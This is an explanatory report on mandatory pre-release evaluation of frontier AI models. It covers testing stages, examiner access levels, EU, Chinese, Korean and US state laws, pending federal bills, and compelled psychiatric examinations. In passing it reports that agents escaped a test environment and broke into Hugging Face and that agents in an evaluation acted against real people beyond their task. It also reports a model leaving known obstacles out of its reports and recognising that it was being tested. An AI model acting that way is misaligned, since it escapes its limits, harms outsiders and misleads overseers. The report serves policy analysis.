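# Mandatory evaluation of AI systems before release: who benefits, and can compulsion be justified?

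## What is a mandatory pre-deployment evaluation, and who takes part in it?

A pre-deployment evaluation tests an artificial intelligence (AI) model for dangerous capabilities, unsafe behaviour or weak safeguards before the developer releases the model or puts it to use inside the company. The evaluation is mandatory where the law requires the developer to submit to it and enforces that requirement with a penalty or a bar on release. Such laws generally apply to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build these models.

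Much of the testing still happens inside the companies that develop the models, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. State bodies and private organisations also test models, mostly by agreement with the developer. The state bodies include the AI Security Institute in the United Kingdom and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States. A voluntary evaluation goes through the same stages that a law would make compulsory.

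### One evaluation from start to finish

SecureBio, a private organisation that tests AI models for biological risk, examined OpenAI's flagship model GPT-6.2 Astra by agreement in the three weeks before its release on November 17, 2026. The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (SecureBio, 2026) gives the dates and scores.

The risk was that someone might use the model's knowledge of biology to cause harm. An examiner has to measure both what the model can do and whether its safeguards keep that ability from people who would misuse it. OpenAI trains the model to refuse dangerous requests and also uses separate programs, called classifiers, to block dangerous exchanges whether or not the model refuses.

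Access began on October 26. OpenAI supplied several variants of the same trained model: one with the biological classifiers off, one with both layers of protection off, and others with full safeguards. The examiner needs the variants with safeguards removed because refusals reveal little about what a model can do, and the fully safeguarded ones because those are what the public will use.

Capability tests came in two forms. Question sets measured knowledge, and on a virology test the variant without classifiers answered about 61% of questions correctly, compared with a human expert baseline of 21.6%. Longer tasks measured whether the model could do research alone, for example by rebuilding a published biological software tool from the papers about it. For a cybersecurity test, the AI Security Institute spent five months building a simulated company network for models to break into. GPT-6.2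 Astra, without the guardrails of the public version, succeeded in all 12 attempts, the fastest in 5 hours and 18 minutes, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

Safeguard tests check whether the model refuses requests it should refuse. SecureBio gave the model both hazardous and harmless queries, since a safeguard that blocks ordinary biology is also faulty. Its virologists questioned the model by hand. In red-teaming, examiners try to defeat the safeguards with misleading instructions, role play and repeated questioning until they succeed or run out of time.

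Behavioural tests examine what a model does when nobody has asked it for anything harmful. OpenAI ran its own tests of this kind. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the commentator thezvi, quotes results in which GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, and showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested.

SecureBio delivered preliminary findings on October 30. The most important was that, with the classifiers off, the model refused only 2.1% of requests in a test of one hazardous task, whereas earlier pre-release models had refused them all. The classifiers blocked every such request, so an ordinary customer would still have been refused. But a determined user may get around the classifiers, and OpenAI may turn them off for customers it trusts. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant, which refused every request. The final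 report followed on November 13, four days before release, and the public summary on December 2, two weeks after release.

Developers also write their own reports, known as system cards. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers training data, the model's use inside the company, safeguards, and dangerous capabilities in three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

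OpenAI judged its own models by its own standard, both when it decided to release this one and when it held back an earlier version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in September. It held back the earlier version because the model fell short at "staying within scope and authorization", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

### What the examiner may see

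How much an examiner can find in an evaluation depends on access, meaning what they may see and use. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides it into access to the model, information about the model, and time.

With black-box access, an examiner can send queries to the model, including variants with the safeguards off, and read the answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. With white-box access, the examiner can inspect the whole system, including its internal activations (the numbers that pass through the network as it works), and train the model further. Charnock and colleagues combine model access and information into three levels.

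| Level | Access to the model | Information | Where it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model of low risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A step-change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the result |

The levels are a proposal. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls only for "appropriate" access and does not define the term. The time examiners get also varies. Two outside examiners had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, while SecureBio had 18 days between first access and final report.

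Deeper access should help an examiner miss fewer dangers and raise fewer false alarms. But it takes up the developer's staff time and raises the risk that trade secrets or the model itself will leak. Charnock and colleagues think that companies can contain these risks with methods from other industries, such as temporary accounts, on-site reading rooms and non-disclosure agreements. They add that companies often accept outside assessment without any legal duty, so the benefits may well outweigh the drawbacks. This is a fair inference for companies that volunteer, but weak evidence about a developer that refuses.

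How much access helps an examiner depends on the task. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) simulated audits in which they varied the examiner's access, number of queries and computing power. Extra queries and computing power helped more than access in estimating how differently a model treats two groups of people. Access to the model's internals was decisive in catching a developer that passes off the model's response to one input as its response to another. Both experiments used small classifiers that the researchers had trained, so the exact trade-offs may not carry over to frontier models. The result on manipulation is still relevant to mandatory evaluation, because a developer that did not want to be examined has more reason to mislead the examiner.

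The same paper gives an example of narrow access. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that act on their own over many steps) escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices conducting the only outside investigation. They could address seven questions agreed in advance, could not query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI redact non-public information from their report.

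### Evaluation, audit and licence

An evaluation examines a model, while an audit examines a company, including how it guards its systems, uses models internally and makes decisions about safety. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define a frontier AI audit as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, together with an evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. They argue that testing only the model can mislead, because harm may come from a model that is stolen or that the company never releases.

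Audits also vary in how far they rely on the company's word. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which they regard as the best of current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company provides. At the highest, auditors could rule out any material deception by the company, but the top two levels are not yet feasible.

A law can require an evaluation or an audit and still leave the developer free to release the model whatever the findings. Under a licensing system, the developer needs the state's permission, which can be refused. Medicines are licensed in this way, so a manufacturer must test a new drug and then wait for a regulator to approve it before sale. A licensing system will normally require some form of evaluation, but a duty to be evaluated need not lead to licensing.

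### What each party gives and receives

The developer whose system is evaluated provides access, staff time and some confidential information, and the evaluation may delay the system's release. In return, the developer learns of faults in time to fix them, as OpenAI did, and can cite an outside opinion when customers or governments ask about safety. An audit may also help reduce its liability for AI harms under one of California's new laws, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

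The examiner contributes expertise and receives access, reputation and sometimes a fee. An examiner paid by the developer has a reason to please it. Brundage and colleagues therefore want disclosure of financial ties, cooling-off periods for staff who move between auditors and developers, and other ways to pay examiners.

The state may order the examination, carry it out, or both. It contributes legal force and sometimes classified facilities, and it gains more than public safety. *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 announcement from NIST, CAISI's parent agency, lists a clear understanding of "the state of international AI competition" as one purpose of the agreements. Developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced safeguards or none, so officials learn what the strongest systems can do before the public does.

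Rival developers take no part in an evaluation, but it can affect their competitive position. An examiner that works for several companies may carry know-how from one to another. Complying with a legal duty may also burden small firms more than large ones. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, has warned against letting corporations use safety concerns to lobby for rules that create an anti-competitive "moat", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

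Users may wait longer for a product, and it may refuse more of their requests. If it is safer, both users and people who never use it benefit. But the test itself can also put outsiders at risk. In August 2026 the AI Security Institute disclosed that agents in one of its cyber evaluations had acted against real people, beyond the limits of their task. It paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, tightened controls on internet access and added live monitoring. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute was able to resume most of its evaluation work by October 1.

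### Degrees of compulsion

Compulsion comes in degrees, which differ in what a developer loses by refusing.

Under a voluntary agreement, a developer that refuses an evaluation loses little more than goodwill. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations under such agreements by May 2026. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that Britain's AI Security Institute would not get to test the two companies' new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one. The White House had reportedly asked both companies to hold the models back pending an American review. Voluntary access can therefore fail because of a government that is not party to the agreement. In October, a minister confirmed that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The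 Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

A public pledge is slightly more binding. On September 29, 2026, the leaders of six technology companies signed a White House accord that includes checks by third-party auditors. The accord has no formal enforcement, but such commitments can over time shape what counts as reasonable conduct, including for companies that did not sign, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026).

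The next step is to make evaluation a condition of government contracts. A developer that refuses loses the government as a customer but can still sell to others. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments write audit requirements into procurement, with the strictest terms for systems in health and defence.

A duty on developers to test their own systems applies whether or not they sell to the state. California's SB 53 comes close to this by requiring frontier developers to maintain and publish a safety framework describing how they will assess and manage severe risks. The developer is accountable for its testing but still chooses the tests and judges the results.

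A company loses that control when the law requires it to admit an outside examiner. Illinois's SB 315 imposes duties like California's and adds independent safety compliance audits, as The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* notes. These audits cover the company, so they are not quite outside evaluations of each model before release. Without such a law, an outside examiner has access to much less information. New York has set up a state-run testing centre, but it can study only what AI companies disclose publicly, as Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* points out.

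The strictest form is licensing, which bars release without approval. Medicines are again an existing example. US federal policy on AI has taken the opposite approach. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of June 2, 2026, plans a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. It states that nothing in that plan authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

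### From agreements to duties

Official interest in testing is only a few years old. A White House order of October 2023 called for "robust, reliable, repeatable, and standardized evaluations" of AI systems. OpenAI and Anthropic made testing agreements with the US government in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments of that year also included external evaluation. The European Code of Practice followed in 2025.

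SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and the New York and Illinois laws take effect at the start of 2027. Incidents like the one at Hugging Face have since added pressure for further rules. *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (Random Lengths News, 2026) reports that on November 18, 2026, California's governor released recommendations that would require independent safety testing throughout training, development and deployment, and would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Britain's AI Security Institute, by contrast, writes in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it is not seeking to mandate requirements for developers.

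States have compelled examinations in the name of protection before, notably in forensic psychiatry, where a court may order someone to undergo an examination to settle a legal question. Both there and with AI, compulsion raises the questions of who benefits from an examination that the examined party did not choose, and what could justify forcing it on a party that refuses.

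## Which laws require evaluation, and what does refusal cost?

Very few laws in force let a government require an AI developer to give an outside examiner access to an unreleased model. Most existing rules require developers to test their own models, publish their methods and report serious incidents. Stricter proposals, under which an examiner would work inside the company or an official could refuse a release, were still pending in the US Congress in early December 2026. China checks services before they open to the public, but mainly examines the content they may generate.

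The penalty depends on what a developer refuses to do. A developer may skip legally required tests, withhold documents, deny an examiner access to the model, or release the model against an order. Some laws punish one of these heavily and another not at all.

### The European Union

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, and to reduce the dangers they find. The Act presumes systemic risk once training has taken more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A provider is a company that places a model on the European market, wherever it has its headquarters.

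The provider's own staff may do the testing. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that even the EU does not require a third party. The Code of Practice gives much more detail on how to assess a model, but it binds only the companies that sign it.

The European Commission's AI Office enforces these rules and can demand documents and information under Article 91. If the answers are insufficient, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model under Article 92 or appoint independent experts to do so. It may ask for access through a programming interface or for the source code. Under Article 93, the Commission can then require changes, restrict the model's availability or have it withdrawn.

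Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a provider that, intentionally or through negligence, fails to give it access to a model for an evaluation. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. According to Mondaq, the same ceiling applies to a company that ignores a request for information or gives misleading answers. To take the model off the market, the Commission would have to act separately under Article 93.

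The text of the EU AI Act suggests that the Commission can evaluate general-purpose models only after release, although some press reports, such as *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), say it can also do so before. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market, and Schwab and colleagues describe Articles 91 to 93 as powers of post-market supervision. The Commission may learn of a model before release, because a developer must notify it within two weeks of knowing that the model will cross the computing threshold, but notification does not give the Commission a right to test the model. A developer would therefore probably face no fine for refusing access the day before release, but could face the maximum fine for refusing the day after.

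The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information on August 29, according to Mondaq. One set went to developers of advanced models and covered safety, security, independent external evaluations and monitoring after release. The Commission did not name the recipients. The other set concerned copyright and transparency and went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

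Mondaq calls these requests legally binding. The Act also allows "simple" requests, which a company may decline to answer, but these apply to certain AI systems that the AI Office supervises, not to general-purpose models. A request for information requires much less of a developer than an evaluation does. The developer has to describe its tests, and the AI Office then has to decide whether to believe the description or ask for the model.

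### Other countries

South Korea's Framework Act on AI, in force since January 2026, also requires developers to assess and manage the risks of systems above a computing threshold. Under Article 30, a company offering high-impact AI should try to have it verified or certified beforehand. The government can order a company to correct a breach, but the maximum fine for defying the order is 30 million won, or about $20,000. A fine of that size is unlikely to influence a company that spends billions on training.

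China has the clearest example of mandatory evaluation before launch. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services (2023) require a security assessment of any public-facing service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. The provider assesses its service, often with outside help, and files the results with the Cyberspace Administration of China, whose local offices may also test the model. The provider cannot lawfully open the service to the public until this process is complete, and the authorities can suspend a service that breaks the rules.

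These assessments have a different purpose from the evaluations in the previous section. The technical standard that Chinese providers have followed since 2024 lists 31 kinds of risk, including political content, discrimination, privacy violations and unreliable answers. It calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. A model could pass without anyone measuring how much it would help someone build a weapon. China's system therefore shows that a state can hold back AI services until it has checked them, but it provides much less evidence on whether the same method works for catastrophic risks.

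Elsewhere, many provisions call for evaluation, but few are binding. Schwab and colleagues examined twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, a group that includes the EU, Britain, Japan, India and Brazil but not the United States or China. They found 136 provisions on evaluation and verification across sixteen of the twenty, but only six were in binding law. Four of those six required someone to carry out an evaluation, and two applied to the company that built the model (Article 55 of the EU Act and Article 30 of the Korean Act).

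The study's abstract uses a stricter count, under which no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on model developers. The difference seems to depend on how one classifies Korea. Since Article 30 calls for companies to try to obtain certification, the stricter count probably better reflects what a developer can be made to do.

Self-assessment was the most common form of examination, appearing in 90 of the 136 provisions, while 30 allowed an independent third party. Most of the rules named a type of test without defining a failing result. Eleven jurisdictions had a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's could act on what it found. Britain's AI Security Institute has no statutory mandate and tests the models that companies choose to submit.

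Rules can put pressure on companies even when they aren't legally binding. Japan requires tests of generative AI through its purchasing rules, which bind only companies that want to sell to the government. But a Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". Schwab and colleagues coded the wording of the rules and did not observe how companies respond to them. They also took some of their categories from the EU Act, so the EU's rules were bound to look more complete than others.

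Chile, Brazil, Nigeria and Kenya have drafted bills that would require evaluation, but none had passed when the study closed on July 30, 2026. Two Chilean experts did not expect their country's bill to advance in its present form. Australia's main national AI instrument was still advisory then, and its safety institute had no enforcement powers. More than half of the 25 Australian evaluation provisions came from the state of New South Wales, and those apply mostly to the government's own use of AI.

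### American states

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Besides a safety framework, these developers must publish a summary of their risk assessments before releasing a new frontier model. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

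A developer that turns away an outside evaluator does not necessarily break SB 53. It may do so if it promised outside testing in its published framework, because the law also penalizes developers that fail to follow what they have published. A developer can therefore lower its risk of a fine by promising less.

New York's RAISE Act is similar, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring an independent audit of the company. None of the three states requires official approval before a release.

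California has also considered incentives instead of penalties. SB 813, which state senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, proposed voluntary certification of AI models by state-approved private bodies. A developer that obtained certification would gain some protection against lawsuits over harm caused by the model. Under the state's 2026 framework for verifying AI auditors, an audit may similarly reduce a developer's liability. Under either arrangement, a developer that refuses evaluation gives up a legal advantage.

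### Who would examine developers under the federal bills

Congress has not passed a law requiring the evaluation of frontier models, but its proposals have grown stricter in a few months. A bipartisan draft from June 2026 would have given CAISI $100 million a year to evaluate AI systems and write voluntary guidelines (FedScoop, *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) lists three serious frontier AI bills as of the start of December: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft of the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

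An older bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would give the task to government scientists. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it in September 2025. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy for systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over materials such as code, training data and model weights.

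The SAFE AI Act would also use government examiners, placing them inside the companies. Its sponsors are Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican. They published an outline on November 19 (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), and a discussion draft followed. According to Hashim and colleagues, evaluators would test models before the developer used them internally or released them, and the models would have to meet government safety standards.

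The FRONTIER Act relies on independent verification organisations, private examiners that the government would license. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets out duties that grow with the size of the developer:

| Developer | Size over the preceding 36 months | Main duties |
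|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any size, if it has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Also publish and follow a safety framework, and undergo a yearly compliance audit |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Also retain a licensed verifier for continuing assessment |

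A verifier could see unredacted records at any time and would judge whether the company's safeguards were adequate. Under the bill, safeguards are adequate if they make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a foreseeable danger that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. This test leaves much to the verifier's judgement, since it has to estimate both the chance of a rare disaster and the value of a product that may not yet be on sale.

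The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would use licensing to keep verifiers honest. A verifier would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry. It would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to act on its advice. This would give verifiers a reason to report faults even to the clients who pay them.

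The MONITOR Act would also rely on private verifiers. Senator Adam Schiff introduced it on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. In October, he had argued that companies could not be left to police themselves, because those that put safety first risk falling behind their rivals, MeriTalk reports in *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*.

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which would also use private evaluators, registered with the Commerce Department. Developers could pay the evaluators directly as long as the fee did not depend on the result, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*. The draft builds on Anthropic's June 2026 policy framework, which would cover companies that develop very large models and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Baker Botts'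 *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that evaluators would regularly review each developer and its models.

### Who could stop a release under the federal bills

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would bar developers from releasing a model unless they took part in the testing programme, with a penalty of at least $1 million a day for a breach. But the bill sets no pass mark, so a developer that cooperated fully could release a model that had done badly. Congress would have to decide later whether to add a stricter system.

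The FRONTIER Act would not make release depend on an evaluation either. A very large developer that refused to deal with a verifier could face penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, or up to $365 million for a single violation that lasted a year. The Secretary of Commerce could stop a model only after finding that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A verifier that reached the same conclusion would have 72 hours to refer the case.

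The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, internal use or release. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal only on a fresh finding. The developer could ask for a rapid hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to a federal court. Defying an order would carry a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day, and a wilful violation would be a crime. The penalty for defying an order would be ten times that for refusing an examination, but a developer that refuses the examination may prevent the Secretary from finding the evidence needed for an order.

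Anthropic's draft sets a similar threshold of harm but gives the final decision to a judge. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. The Commerce Department would then have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model, and no other agency could suspend it, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. A developer could not lose its right to release a model merely for refusing an evaluation.

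Critics thought this too weak. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act (The Straits Times, *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*). *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is today. The objection has some force because the draft would remove powers that other agencies may already have. In the draft's favour, a judge is harder to pressure than a cabinet member and would have to hear evidence.

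On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation that would go further. It would include risk assessments before training or internal use, independent testing, and government authority to block unsafe models. It might also make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

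The MONITOR Act would require licences for advanced models, so the government would not have to prove an emergency to stop one. A developer that refused to be examined would have no licence. The SAFE AI Act would have a similar effect by setting safety standards and letting the Secretary of Commerce block unacceptably dangerous models. It would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require human oversight of AI research. Most of its provisions would take effect only after 18 months, although the Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once. Hashim and colleagues consider the 18-month delay the draft's biggest problem.

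The AI Kill Switch Act is often discussed alongside these bills but would not require routine evaluation. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in July 2026. It would require operators of the most powerful systems to remain able to shut them down. They would also have to report incidents within 15 days, after which the Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) gives the penalties as up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

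The bill covers systems that a company offers to others and incidents that occur outside structured testing. On a plain reading, it might not have covered the Hugging Face breach, which helped prompt the bill, because the breach began during a test and involved an unreleased model. OpenAI had disclosed the breach two days before the bill appeared. According to a statement of support published by Rep. Ted Lieu's office, the bill would fill a gap in the law, since no law guarantees that a developer can shut down a system that malfunctions or slips out of human control.

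Other proposals are at an earlier stage. Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have drafted a bill on catastrophic risk. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that negotiators wanted the bill to include a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models, and that the draft would override state AI laws. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act would create a framework for testing before release, according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

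Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed federal charters for AI companies, modelled on those of national banks. High-risk systems would need federal approval, and a company without a charter could not operate. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes the proposal as a legislative framework that has not yet been introduced as a bill. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a permanent ban on "superintelligence", which would leave developers no test to pass, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

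Whichever proposal advances, Congress will have to decide whether it overrides state laws. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from imposing new duties on transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports. A developer would have faced one federal examiner instead of several state ones. Under Trahan's revised summary of November 19, the bill would override only weaker state laws and keep more protective ones, according to Broadband Breakfast, which found no new bill text a week later. Obernolte led the original bill but has not formally joined the revised one, Hashim and colleagues note.

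None of these bills is close to becoming law. Obernolte said in September that he hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and perhaps a vote on a wider package in December (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). When the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, any bills that have not passed will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers, by at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). That helps the stricter bills, but President Trump has repeatedly rejected further AI regulation and could veto them.

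### Voluntary schemes

Federal policy for now relies on developers agreeing to evaluation. Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, also required a framework of standards for its voluntary scheme. The White House had reportedly shared a draft with developers for comment by July 27. According to Lau and colleagues, it had not published the draft by the end of the month, so outsiders could not judge what the tests would involve.

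The White House accord of September 29 now has some deadlines. Officials met the six signatories, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, on December 3. CNA (2026) reports that each company is to hire an outside auditor and set up an internal team to oversee its models' safety by December 31, 2026. By the same date, the companies are to announce how they will keep their models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies "will aim to" have an independent board committee review their compliance by then.

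Trump has called the accord "morally binding". A company that missed the December deadline would face embarrassment and perhaps the administration's displeasure, but no fine. The agreement also leaves the developer to hire its own auditor.

### The schemes compared

| Scheme | Who is examined, and by whom | When | Cost of refusal | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **In force or enacted** | | | | |
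| EU AI Act | Providers of models with systemic risk, by their own staff; the AI Office can follow up | AI Office: after the model reaches the market | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The Commission, after the model reaches the market |
| South Korea's Framework Act | AI companies, mostly by themselves | Before and after release | Up to 30 million won for defying a corrective order | The government, by corrective order |
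| China's generative AI rules | Providers of public services, by themselves and officials | Before public launch | No lawful launch | The Cyberspace Administration |
| California, New York and Illinois | Large frontier developers, by themselves; also by an outside auditor in Illinois | Model reports at or before release; audits separately | California: up to $1 million per violation. New York: up to $1 million, then $3 million | No approval needed |
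| **Federal bills and drafts** | | | | |
| Hawley–Blumenthal | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, by the Department of Energy | Before release | At least $1 million a day, and no lawful release | Nobody, once the developer has taken part |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Very large developers, by licensed private verifiers | Continuously | Up to $1 million per violation per day | Secretary of Commerce, for imminent catastrophic risk |
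| MONITOR Act | Developers of advanced models, with private verifiers | Before release | No approval to release | The federal licensing authority |
| SAFE AI Act | Frontier developers, by government evaluators | Before internal use or release | The government may block the release | Secretary of Commerce |
| AI Kill Switch Act | No routine examination | After an incident | Up to $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an emergency order | Department of Homeland Security |
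| Anthropic's draft | The largest developers, by registered private evaluators | At regular intervals | Refusal alone could not block a release | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
| **Voluntary** | | | | |
| Executive Order 14409 | Developers that agree, by the government | Up to 30 days before other trusted partners get access | No legal penalty | Nobody, under the order |
| White House accord | Six signatories, by auditors they hire | Auditors due by December 31, 2026 | No formal penalty | Nobody, under the accord |

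### Does Washington already approve releases?

The US government has already taken frontier models out of use without a law on evaluation. Access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 stopped on June 12, 2026, and returned on July 1. According to The News International, Anthropic attributed the suspension to US export controls, which the government lifted on June 30. Lau and colleagues also say the standoff ended when export controls on the two models were lifted.

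Export-control law lets the Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends a technology abroad or shares it with foreign nationals, in order to keep sensitive goods and knowledge from foreign rivals. Customers in many countries use AI models over the internet, which may explain how a limit on exports could take a model offline altogether. The government can impose such a limit even if the model has not failed a safety evaluation, and Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the usual forms of judicial review. A developer facing such a limit has fewer safeguards than the FRONTIER Act would give it.

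The suspension also came during an open conflict between the company and the government. The Straits Times notes that the Trump administration had banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February. This does not prove that the June restrictions were a reprisal, but the legal basis of a suspension matters because, if the government doesn't have to publish a safety finding, it is difficult to tell whether a suspension is meant to protect the public or punish the company.

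Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act's licensing system would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. If so, American developers already need permission in practice. The June suspension supports this view, as do the reported requests that OpenAI and Anthropic withhold new models from Britain's AI Security Institute. A company that has seen the government switch off a rival's best models has good reason to wait when officials ask it to.

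The evidence does not yet show a general system of approval. The executive order disclaims any licensing requirement, the accord has no formal enforcement, and the June restrictions applied to two models from one company. The US government has shown that it can interrupt access to a model and has reportedly asked companies to hold models back, but it has not published a rule requiring its consent for every frontier release. An informal request can still delay a release as effectively as a licensing requirement, and it gives the developer no published standard to meet and no decision to appeal.

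## How do courts compel psychiatric examinations, and what happens to a person who refuses?

A court may order a forensic examination by a psychiatrist or psychologist when its decision depends on a person's mental state. The examination is meant to inform the court, not to treat the person. The person often has good reason to keep quiet, because their answers may help the government convict them, confine them or, in some American states, execute them.

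Two constitutional guarantees govern these examinations in the United States. The Fifth Amendment privilege against self-incrimination means that nobody has to testify against themselves in a criminal case. Due process requires the state to follow fair procedures before it takes away someone's liberty. In most of the leading cases, the person examined disputed how long the state could hold them for an examination or what it could do with their answers, but not a court's power to order one.

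### The main examinations

| Examination | Legal question | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness to stand trial | Does the defendant understand the charges, and can they help their lawyer? | To avoid trying someone who cannot defend themselves |
| Sanity at the time of the act | Did the defendant's mental state remove or reduce their criminal responsibility? | To test a defence that the defendant has raised |
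| Dangerousness at sentencing | Will the defendant probably commit more violent crimes? | To choose a sentence that protects the public |
| Civil commitment | Does the person have a mental disorder that makes them dangerous? | To treat the person and protect the public |

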